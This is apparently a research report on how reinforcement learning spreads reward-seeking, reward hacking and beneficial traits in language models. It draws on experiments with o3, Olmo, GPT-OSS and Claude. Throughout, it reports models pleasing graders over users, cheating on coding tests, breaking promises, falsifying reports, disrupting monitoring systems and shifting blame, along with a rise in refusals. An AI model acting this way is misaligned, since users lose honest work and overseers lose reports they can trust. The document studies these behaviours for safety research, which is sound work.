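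The definition covers models with different motives. One might pursue approval as an end in itself, and another might pursue it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. They act alike while a grader has power over them, but the second has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* recalls that many people who first read the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". They meant that it wanted reward only for the task in front of it, which they found less worrying. The tendency can also depend on context. A model may think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation, so a measurement on coding tasks doesn't establish how the model would advise a charity.

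### Why reward need not become a goal

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training a model on reward is no general reason to expect it to pursue reward. An update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action, so it strengthens the pursuit of reward only if computations about reward helped produce that action.

An agent might start with random parameters and earn a reward of 1 whenever it touches a gold coin. The coin is on the screen for several steps before the reward arrives, but the reward never appears there. At first the agent touches coins by accident. The features active at those moments are the coin's colour and position, so training reinforces the agent's responses to them, and before long it collects nearly every coin.

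By then the baseline predicts the reward fairly well, so the advantage is close to zero. If the agent later becomes able to represent reward, that representation will receive hardly any credit. This is the same blocking effect as in the three-feature policy. Even if the agent learns that coins matter in training only because of a number in the code, that knowledge alone would give it no reason to prefer the number to the coin.

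Brown and Young's maze agents fit this account well. They learned to pursue the visible causes of their rewards, and nothing in their experience could have given them a concept of reward to pursue instead.

But the argument depends on the agent having no usable concept of reward when training begins, and on the same visible object bringing the reward throughout. Both conditions hold for the coin agent but often fail for language models.

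### A concept that is useful in every environment

A language model has read about exams, unit tests (small programs that check other programs), leaderboards and reinforcement learning itself, so it can reason about what a checker would look for even on the first task it attempts. It also trains in many environments. One rewards collecting coins, another writing working code, and a third replying politely to a customer. All of these environments have a grader, though they have no visible object in common.

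*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations of this kind as environment-invariant. It uses "motivation" to mean a high-level feature that sits between the model's inputs and the lower-level features that select tokens, without implying that the model feels anything. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* similarly argues that a model is more likely to learn circuits that are simple and useful across all its training distributions.

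To learn to pursue its grader's approval, a model must know about graders and must also get more reward when it thinks about the grader than when it just does the task. If a program checks whether a sum is right, the best way to get the reward is to do the sum, and thinking about the program adds nothing. Thinking about the grader helps when the grader has quirks, such as a hidden test that accepts only one format.

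There is some evidence that representing graders helps a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

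The o3 model often reasoned explicitly about graders. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit this reasoning, two saved copies of the model wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one transcript, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked that transcript for its clarity. Because a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does, they wanted a measurement that didn't depend on that reasoning.

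### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

If a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards, changing that belief should change how it acts. The obvious way to change the belief is to describe the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may not believe the description or may think it is a test. One model chose what users preferred over what the prompt said the grader preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

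Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos, interviews and textbook passages set in a world where, for instance, OpenAI's automated code graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. Other documents described users who prefer explicit loops. They then trained copies of the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. They used about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens, for each preference and trained each copy on two sets. The documents described what graders and users prefer but never how AI models respond, because a model trained on such descriptions might simply imitate them.

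A single belief turned out to be ambiguous. In an early version, the researchers used a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that hears only of the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The final method always puts two parties in conflict and trains a second copy with their preferences swapped:

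gap = R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and R is the share of valid answers that contain it. A model that usually uses comprehensions, regardless of what either party wants, has a high R in both copies and a gap of zero. A model that always obeys the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always obeys the other party has a gap of −1. When averaging, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1−R)), because a rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

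The researchers used three choices of Python style in which neither option is better: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors or stops at them. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation, which served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it when coding.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. In a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The rise was much smaller in a version of Kimi K2.5 in which, by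 Redwood's account, reward hacking was less firmly established.

### Grader-following over one o3 training run

The main experiment used checkpoints (copies saved during training) from one capabilities-focused RL run on o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader trended upward from early to late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or the regulation. When the conflict was between two other parties, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. RL seems to have made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to everyone whose preferences it had read about.

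Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with honesty. In their test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 samples per condition.

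| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished. It was much less honest than the earlier one when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model faces consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

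The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% isn't evidence that they made the model dishonest. The documents about a grader that favours honesty removed most of that dishonesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect regardless of who favoured it.

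### Other explanations for the gap

A late checkpoint is more capable, so it might only be better at applying what it has read. For coding style, the gaps between parties other than the grader stayed flat, which counts against this explanation. The explanation is harder to dismiss for the honesty experiment, because the grader was always one of the two parties.

The content of the documents is a greater worry. One of them called comprehensions a strong signal of Python expertise and claimed a 96% pass rate for solutions that used them. A model trying only to write expert code might follow that advice regardless of who was grading. The researchers gave each party equally flattering documents of similar length and variety, which helps, but they accept that some unnoticed difference could favour one party. On some tasks the models also rarely recalled what they had read, and the documents can't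 affect the gap when the model doesn't recall them.

All of the o3 results come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The model also had no safety training, so the results can't be applied to the o3 that OpenAI released.

### The attempt with Olmo 3

In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

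The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | o3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Closed, size unpublished | Open, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| Checkpoints | Several from within one RL run | Published ones from before and after RLVR |
| Other training | No safety training in the run | Imitation and preference training before RLVR |
| Investigators | Apollo Research and OpenAI | A participant in a training course |

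The sizes come from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3.1 7B RL-Zero Math*. OpenAI hasn't published how much RL o3 received, but o3 probably received far more than Olmo 3, over a wider range of tasks. If grader-following grows with the amount and variety of RL, Olmo 3 may not have had enough of either to develop it.

The training before RL could matter too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model remarked that it might be under evaluation. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially with imitation training, collapsed with preference training, and rose again with RLVR. RLVR therefore started from a model that seldom mentioned being tested. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes RL as a rich-get-richer process, in which tendencies that are common at the start gain the most. A rare habit of thinking about graders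 would then be at a disadvantage.

About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the frequency of these remarks in the 32-billion-parameter model. RL can therefore make an Olmo model talk more about being tested, but vigji's result suggests that this need not make it side with the grader. That is consistent with the distinction between metagaming and reward-seeking.

A smaller model might also fail to act on what it reads. To test for this, one could train a copy of Olmo 3 to please graders, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and apply the same documents. If that copy showed a large gap in the grader's favour, the null result would be good evidence that Olmo's RLVR did not produce reward-seeking. If it showed no gap, the method would not work on Olmo, and the comparison before and after RLVR would be uninformative.

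### How training spreads a trait that earns no reward

No grader in o3's training is likely to have given marks for thinking about graders. To explain how such a trait can spread anyway, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the probabilities of whole answers. Let s measure how much of a trait an answer has, and let T be the average of s over everything the model might write. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

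ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The last term, an average over answers, matters only if the amount of the trait in the same answer changes, as it might if the trait were a pattern of activations. If the trait depends only on the answer's text, Δs is zero and the covariance is the whole change. Biologists call this equation the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe natural selection.

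Take a coding task on which a model passes 40% of the time, with invented numbers. The trait is mentioning the tests.

| Answer | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the tests, passes | 15% | 1.15 | 17.25% |
| Mentions the tests, fails | 5% | 0.90 | 4.5% |
| No mention, passes | 25% | 1.15 | 28.75% |
| No mention, fails | 55% | 0.90 | 49.5% |

The update reinforces every passing answer equally, whether or not it mentions the tests. Yet the share of answers that mention them rises from 20% to 21.75%, because such answers are more common among the passes than among the failures. The covariance is 0.2175 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.0175, which equals the rise. If 20% of both the passes and the failures had mentioned the tests, the share would have stayed at 20%. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker.

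They tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. Across runs, they made the suggestion correct between 10% and 90% of the time. They then measured sycophancy by giving the model the same question with two different wrong suggestions and seeing whether its answer followed them. In the runs where the suggestion had been right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong one. Estimates from the covariance, added up over 100 updates, closely matched the sycophancy measured directly.

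The equation is true by definition, so the match shows only that one can estimate the covariance from samples. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why the trait and the reward vary together. Trait selection decomposition, a separate framework presented in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it across different models and RL set-ups. The variety of the training may be one such training pressure. *Physics of RL*, which uses an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

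### Fifty environments against one

A small calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that in each environment a model can do one of three things. At first, 20% of the time it follows a habit that works only in that environment, 1% of the time it works out what the grader checks and does that, and the rest of the time it fails. Either kind of success earns a reward of 1, and failure earns 0.

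The policy keeps a number called a logit for each option, and an option's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The average policy-gradient update raises the logit of a successful option by

η × (probability of the option) × (probability of failing)

because the advantage of a success is 1 minus the success rate. (To keep things simple, the logit for failing stays fixed.) All environments share one logit for the grader strategy, while each habit has its own, which changes only when the model trains in that environment. The table shows the result of 2,000 updates with η = 0.1, spread evenly over the environments. The last column gives the chance that the model uses the grader strategy in an environment it has never seen.

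| Training environments | Updates in each | Habit | Grader strategy | Failure | Grader strategy somewhere new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.5% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 200 | 90% | 0.2% | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 40 | 1% | 96.5% | 2.5% | 97% |

With one environment, the habit is twenty times as common as the grader strategy, so it gains twenty times as fast. The success rate soon approaches 100%, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from, as with the gold coins. With 50 environments, each habit gets only a fiftieth of the updates, while the grader strategy still gains from all of them. The two gain equally fast at 20 environments, because each habit starts at 20% and the grader strategy at 1%. If the grader strategy started at 0.1%, matching the habits would take 200 environments and a longer run.

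In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to prevail. The boundary where this happens is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The calculation assumes that everything the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the rest. If only half of each update carries over, the tipping point rises from 20 environments to 39. The strategies may also differ in learnability, meaning how quickly they improve with practice. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that explicit reasoning about reward could help a model find effective strategies, even if the reasoning is of little use at first. If the grader strategy's logit rose twice as fast for this reason, the tipping point would fall back to 19. Fast learning can therefore make up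 for poor transfer, whether the model is learning to pursue the grader's approval or learning a habit that works only in one environment.

Behaviour learned from programs that grade tasks may transfer especially poorly to dealings with people. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, notes that models adjust their behaviour to whoever they believe is judging them, which may confine literal-minded obedience to tasks that a program marks. In that case, o3's habits with unit tests would have little bearing on the charity. Puria also raises a more worrying possibility, without calling it the most likely. A model that knew less about automated graders might learn the same obedience as part of a broader tendency and carry it into its dealings with people.

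A more serious gap in the calculation is that it overlooks another strategy that works in nearly every environment, which is to read the instructions carefully and do what the user wants. Most models probably start out doing this far more often than they think about graders. Varied training environments favour both strategies over narrow habits, so variety alone doesn't explain why a model would become reward-seeking. Training favours reward-seeking over honest effort only where it earns more, which happens when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

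### Meaning or usefulness

The concept of "score" could spread through a model's behaviour because of what the word means or because attending to scores is rewarded in every environment. The evidence so far favours the second explanation. The early o3 checkpoint must already have learned what graders are, yet what it believed about them changed its honesty by only 16 points, and the concept's influence grew with RL. In the arithmetic experiment, the prompts were worded alike across the runs with suggestions, and the model came to follow wrong suggestions almost every time in the runs where following them had usually been rewarded.

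A concept's usefulness seems to determine how much weight the model gives it, while its meaning determines how the model acts on it in a new situation. No reward had taught o3 that graders prefer loops. The checkpoints read this in invented documents and acted on it, which a habit attached only to the word "grader" couldn't have produced.

An experiment could separate the effect of the number's label from the effect of its link to reward by varying them independently. Researchers would train copies of one model in the same 50 environments, giving them several attempts at each task and showing a number after each attempt. The number would be labelled "score" for half the copies and "plims", the meaningless word from the four-name experiment, for the other half. Within each group, the number would track the reward for half the copies and be random for the rest. The researchers would then use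 contrastive documents to teach every copy that one style of code raises the displayed quantity while users prefer the other style.

If usefulness drives the spread, a number that tracks the reward should produce nearly as large a gap when it is called "plims" as when it is called "score", and a random number should produce almost no gap under either name. If the gap instead grew during RL in copies given a random "score" but not in copies given random "plims", the growth would have to come from what the model learned about the word "score" in pretraining, because attending to a random score would never have increased those copies' reward.

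## How far cheating and beneficial traits spread beyond training

Cheating and being beneficial are broader concepts than money, points or score, so they apply in more situations. A charity may wait years for a bequest, but its staff decide every week how honestly to describe their night shelter to funders. If the strong form of the claim is right, a model that earned its rewards by cheating at programming should be more likely to inflate the number of occupied beds, and a model rewarded for honest medical advice should be less likely to. Researchers have tried both kinds of training, and their results conflict.

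### Reward hacking in Anthropic's coding environments

The idea that bad behaviour spreads this way came from research on supervised fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Betley and others trained models to write insecure code that nobody had asked for. The models then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

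In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RL could have the same effect when the narrow behaviour was reward hacking. They first made sure the model knew some ways to pass a coding test without solving the problem, either by continuing its pretraining on invented texts about these tricks, called synthetic documents, or by describing the tricks in the prompt. They then chose coding environments from Anthropic's own training where the tricks worked and ran RL in them, and the model learned to use the tricks.

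Six evaluations measured how far the effects spread. Two consist only of questions, one set about the model's goals and the other from the insecure-code study. The remaining four test whether the model will disrupt a system that monitors it, shift blame onto a colleague, cooperate with people who have bad intentions, or undermine safety research. Misbehaviour rose across the evaluations, starting at about the same point in training as the hacking. When the researchers prevented the hacking, the broader misbehaviour did not develop, so RL on code alone was not enough to cause it.

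This is the best evidence that rewarding a behaviour can shift a whole family of related behaviours, but a later stage of the same experiment complicates it. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the hacking model ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward, using prompts that resembled chat. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave on agentic ones, where it works through a task with tools. If good conduct were a single quantity inside the model, raising it in chat should also have raised it on agentic tasks. More varied safety training did reduce the misbehaviour, which suggests that the ordinary training covered too narrow a range of situations.

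### Weaker effects in open models

Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's environments or Claude's parameters, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open models, two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. It used programming problems that could be cheated with three known tricks, and about 70,000 synthetic documents that taught the models those tricks. When the prompt instead described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. When the models knew the tricks only from the documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

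The table gives misbehaviour rates in the Olmo runs that used documents. The averages imply that two of the six tests found no misbehaviour.

| Run | Average of six tests | Blaming a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

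In the first run, a single test supplies more than four fifths of the average, whereas a model with a generally bad character should misbehave across more scenarios. The comparison for the 7B model is also weak, because a copy trained on the same problems with the tricks disabled drifted slightly towards misbehaviour too. The rise in misbehaviour was clearer in the 32B model.

The institute also found that training on the documents alone, before any RL, increased misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Anthropic had found no such increase. Anyone who compared only the original and final models would wrongly attribute this increase to RL.

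Two other researchers left out the documents and the hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from China, in a wide range of coding environments, and both models found the tricks on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it cheated. The cheating also carried over to tasks that were not in the training, such as a chess game against a much stronger program and a problem where the model could take more processors than it was allowed.

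On Anthropic's six evaluations, however, both models scored about zero. The one exception was a monitoring test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. The researchers then tried to produce broader misbehaviour by adding a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms, so that each further hack would disobey an instruction. Hacking dipped but recovered within a few dozen updates, and the six scores stayed the same.

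Something did generalize here, but it was narrower than dishonesty and appeared inconsistently. In a maze task, the trained models could have searched the computer for the file that set their reward. They mostly didn't look, but the few times they found it, they exploited it. The researchers think the models had learned many tricks and a mild inclination to use them. A model like that might exploit a badly written spreadsheet check at the charity without deceiving a funder.

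### What could explain the disagreement

Differences between the models may explain the different results. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples produced emergent misalignment in both Kimi and GPT-OSS, so they are not immune to it. But they had already been through their developers' full training, while Anthropic's experiment and the Olmo runs with documents began from pretrained models. Kimi and GPT-OSS's earlier safety training may have separated cheating on tests from worse conduct. Small open models may also be less prone to emergent misalignment. When the UK institute fine-tuned Olmo 32B on the insecure code from the original study, its average on the six tests rose by only about four points, so the RL results are not far below the effect of fine-tuning this model on insecure code.

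The documents are a possible explanation that is more relevant to this report's question. A model that discovers a trick by trial and error learns that a certain line of code brings reward. If it has also read seventy thousand documents about reward hacking, it learns that the line belongs to that category, which it may connect with bad faith. RL would then strengthen a concept instead of a line of code. The results fit this explanation, since the effects were strong at Anthropic and moderate at the institute when documents were used, and absent when they were not.

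Two facts count against this explanation. First, Anthropic and the institute also saw misbehaviour when they supplied the tricks through the prompt, so documents are not necessary, although one could reply that a prompt names the category just as a document does. Second, the prompt that forbade cheating also named the category, but it changed nothing. This second fact is weak evidence, because that prompt came after the habits had formed and the models never mentioned it in their reasoning.

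The environments also differed, and the number of tricks available could affect generalisation in either direction. A model with three tricks that always work could memorise them and learn nothing general. Or it could form one simple idea of itself as a cheat, while a model that needs dozens of tricks learns them as separate skills. Nobody has varied the number of tricks while holding the rest fixed. Nearly all the environments in the experiment without documents also involved software engineering, which may have tied the habit of cheating to that kind of work.

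Finally, the concept of reward hacking that models learn in pretraining may be changing. Recent text describes many coding assistants that cheat on tests but are otherwise polite and useful. A model pretrained on such text could associate hacking with an overeager assistant, whereas an older model would have associated it with malice. The same reward would then strengthen different associations. This explanation is speculative, and it would fit Kimi better than GPT-OSS, which is older.

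A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one pretrained model on different documents before RL. The first copy's documents would call the tricks reward hacking. The second's would describe the same tricks as neutral facts about the test software, such as which exit code it counts as a pass. The third's would be unrelated, so that copy would have to find the tricks during RL without help. The researchers would run the six evaluations after training on the documents and again after RL, once all the copies hacked equally often. If only the first copy got worse on the evaluations during RL, the name would have made the difference, as with dollars and acorns.

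### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained for beneficial traits rather than cheating. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait under pressure in twelve domains, including health, law, education and engineering. In one, a user wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within the hour, and the model should decline to update the whole fleet's software for a cosmetic gain. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the reply.

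These conversations made up 5% of the RL data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The comparison model started from the same point and was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power. Jagadeesh and colleagues used no synthetic documents to prepare the model, so the doubt about Anthropic's preparation does not apply. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

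Many independent researchers built the more important tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful tasks, flattery and health advice. The table compares two versions of the training with standard RL.

| Beneficial conversations | Tests improved | Statistically significant gains | Significant losses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 points |
| Health only | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 points |

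The health-only version bears most directly on the strong form. Its extra conversations contained no programming, yet on coding problems that can't be solved honestly, the model avoided hacking in 40.0% of cases, up from 13.6%. It also reasoned less deceptively, scoring 0.663 on one test, up from 0.595. On the questions from the insecure-code study it gained only 3.7 points, which could be chance. Another version, with no health or science conversations, still improved on health tests, so overlap in subject matter can't explain either that improvement or the health-only version's gain on coding problems.

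The most useful control kept the same conversations but changed the reward, which is the reverse of comparing dollars with acorns. Seven of ten selected tests improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the grader rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of the beneficial traits. Reading and writing about honesty and caution was therefore not enough, which rules out the idea that a concept spreads merely because it is present during training.

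Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only the cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

It is harder to rule out that the model behaves well because a prompt looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. The other 37 must then have improved by about 11.5 points on average. The two groups measure different things and may have had different room for improvement, so the gap doesn't prove that the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. Still, 3.6 points is the better guide to what users would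 notice.

The beneficial-trait model's scores also fell less than those of other models when it was prompted or fine-tuned to behave badly. When the models were told to play an adviser who gives bad medical guidance, the comparison model's score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both scores rose by about 0.09 when the models were told to play a careful adviser. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model that had received no RL lost 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, while the beneficial-trait model lost 0.07. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment with the standard-RL model, so it's possible that any long RL run might give the same protection.

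Models seem to have several loosely related beneficial tendencies rather than one concept of "beneficial". Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how a range of OpenAI models ranked on different alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is above chance but very low. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, where chance would give 15% to 21%. Training on fifteen traits at once may have moved several of them together, in which case the results were broad partly because the reward was broad. The health-only version used fewer situations but, as far as the report indicates, did not isolate one trait, so nobody yet knows how far rewarding truthfulness alone would spread.

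### An open replication

OpenAI has not released its environments or data, so Samyani and Jozdien rebuilt the experiment with open ones in *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for about 51,000 answers in total. They reproduced the main results. The model improved on beneficial traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks, and became harder to push into bad behavior with a harmful persona.

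The effects were much weaker on the two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Both guesses are plausible, and they call for different checks. Better conversations should help on all the tests if the data is the obstacle, whereas if the obstacle is room for improvement, the newer models should still gain on the tests where they do worst.

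All the clear successes so far involve models from OpenAI, which developed both GPT-OSS-20B and the models in the original study. OpenAI's earlier training may have grouped these traits together in a way that other developers' training has not. If so, the traits would still generalize through a shared concept, but that concept would come as much from post-training as from pretraining.

### Several policies in one model

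A different account explains broad and narrow spread with the same mechanism. Pretraining text has many authors, and a model that predicts them all may hold many policies, each with its own pattern of behaviour across situations. RL could then change which policy the model expresses and leave the policies themselves alone. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a study presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes this account. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, set it out in full. They write the model as a weighted sum:

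π(a|s) = w₁·π₁(a|s) + w₂·π₂(a|s) + … + wₙ·πₙ(a|s)

Each πᵢ is a fixed policy, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If every weight has a logit, the policy gradient changes the logit of policy i in proportion to

wᵢ·(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two consequences. Policies that earn less than the best one fade towards zero. Among policies that are equally good in training, the one with the larger weight at the start keeps gaining on the others.

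The second result matters for cheating. In an invented example with three policies, one is honest everywhere, one cheats only on coding tests, and one cheats at everything. The training tasks are coding tests on which cheating pays, so both cheating policies earn the same reward. Applying the update in small steps gives these weights.

| Stage | Honest everywhere | Cheats on coding tests | Cheats at everything |
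|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| When half the answers cheat | 50% | 48% | 1.9% |
| When 99% of the answers cheat | 1% | 98.6% | 0.4% |

The general cheat ends up rarer than it began, although it behaved perfectly in training. If the starting weights of the two cheats were swapped, the general cheat would take over, and the same RL run would look like severe emergent misalignment. Changing the size of the reward for cheating would alter the speed but not the outcome. On this account, the conflicting results for reward hacking could arise even if the RL were identical. Anything that alters the starting weights would be enough to produce them, including a few thousand documents that present cheats as bad characters.

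To show that language models can behave like this, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small one, Gemma 3 1B, to respond to multiple-choice science questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question carries the tag "Distribution: A" and refuses when the tag is B. Bob does the opposite. Each reply begins with the character's name, so anyone can see which policy is active. After fine-tuning, the model responded as Alice about half the time.

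The researchers then ran RL on questions with tag A, rewarding only correct answers. The model almost always became Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% it had scored before any of this training, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions under both tags were identical, so the model had not forgotten any science. RL on tag B had the opposite effect.

The pattern also held in larger models and when reading-comprehension and science questions replaced the two tags. It held again with twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six tags. RL on three of the tags brought accuracy on those tags to about 60% and left accuracy on the other three at zero.

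In another version, the tags were years. Some policies stopped cooperating after 2024, others after 2025 or 2026. Training on questions marked 2025 made the model cooperate on that year's questions, and further training on 2026 extended this to 2026. Cooperation on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would see steady progress, but the model would still not cooperate on the next year's tasks.

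The researchers put the policies there themselves, so these experiments show only what can happen. They don't show whether an ordinary model contains a policy that is honest in chat and dishonest in agentic work, though Anthropic's model behaved as if it did. Real policies also share parameters, so RL must change the policies as well as select among them. According to the overlap formula, an update that favours Alice will usually also change what Alice does.

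The account is also compatible with concept-wide spread. In ordinary text, a person who lies to a doctor is more likely than most to lie to an employer. If pretraining has mostly produced policies that are honest about both health and code or about neither, rewarding honesty about health will select policies that are also honest about code, which is what OpenAI observed. The two accounts differ only where a model can tell situations apart and has policies that treat them differently.

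### When a concept decides where a behaviour appears

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, without RL. A fifth of the recipes were fish dishes with a harmful ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, though neither question was about cooking.

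As the weak form predicts, a concept shared with the training data determined where the bad behaviour appeared. But the model had learned from the harmless recipes that this behaviour depended on fish. Mixing harmless tasks that don't involve money into training on a trading game might similarly produce a model that is greedy when money is involved but scrupulous otherwise.

The cue can be a superficial feature such as formatting rather than a meaningful concept. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked the same questions but told the model to format its reply as a Python string, so that only the format resembled the insecure code.

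### A checklist for tests of generalization

These experiments suggest a way to tell whether a model's behavior has changed wherever a concept appears, or only in contexts that resemble training or testing.

1. Ask each question in matched versions, with and without features of the training tasks. A concept-wide change should show in both, and a cued habit mainly in one.
2. Vary format and meaning separately. A question about shelter beds in a coding template, and a question about cheating on code in a plain letter, can show which of the two triggers the behaviour.
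3. Test ordinary conversation and long tasks with tools, and include prompts from real use. Anthropic's model passed the chat-like tests alone, and OpenAI's gains were smaller on real prompts.
4. Report every test as well as the average. An average of 12.8% means something different when one scenario contributes 65% and two contribute nothing.
5. Measure after each stage of training, and keep a comparison copy that trained on the same tasks without the reward for the behaviour. Otherwise documents, or training in general, may get the credit that belongs to RL or the reverse.
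6. See whether performance falls in related situations that the training left out. Learning a shared skill should leave them unchanged or better. A sharp fall on questions the model could answer before suggests that RL has selected a different policy.
7. Count refusals separately, since a model that declines more often can look more honest without being so.
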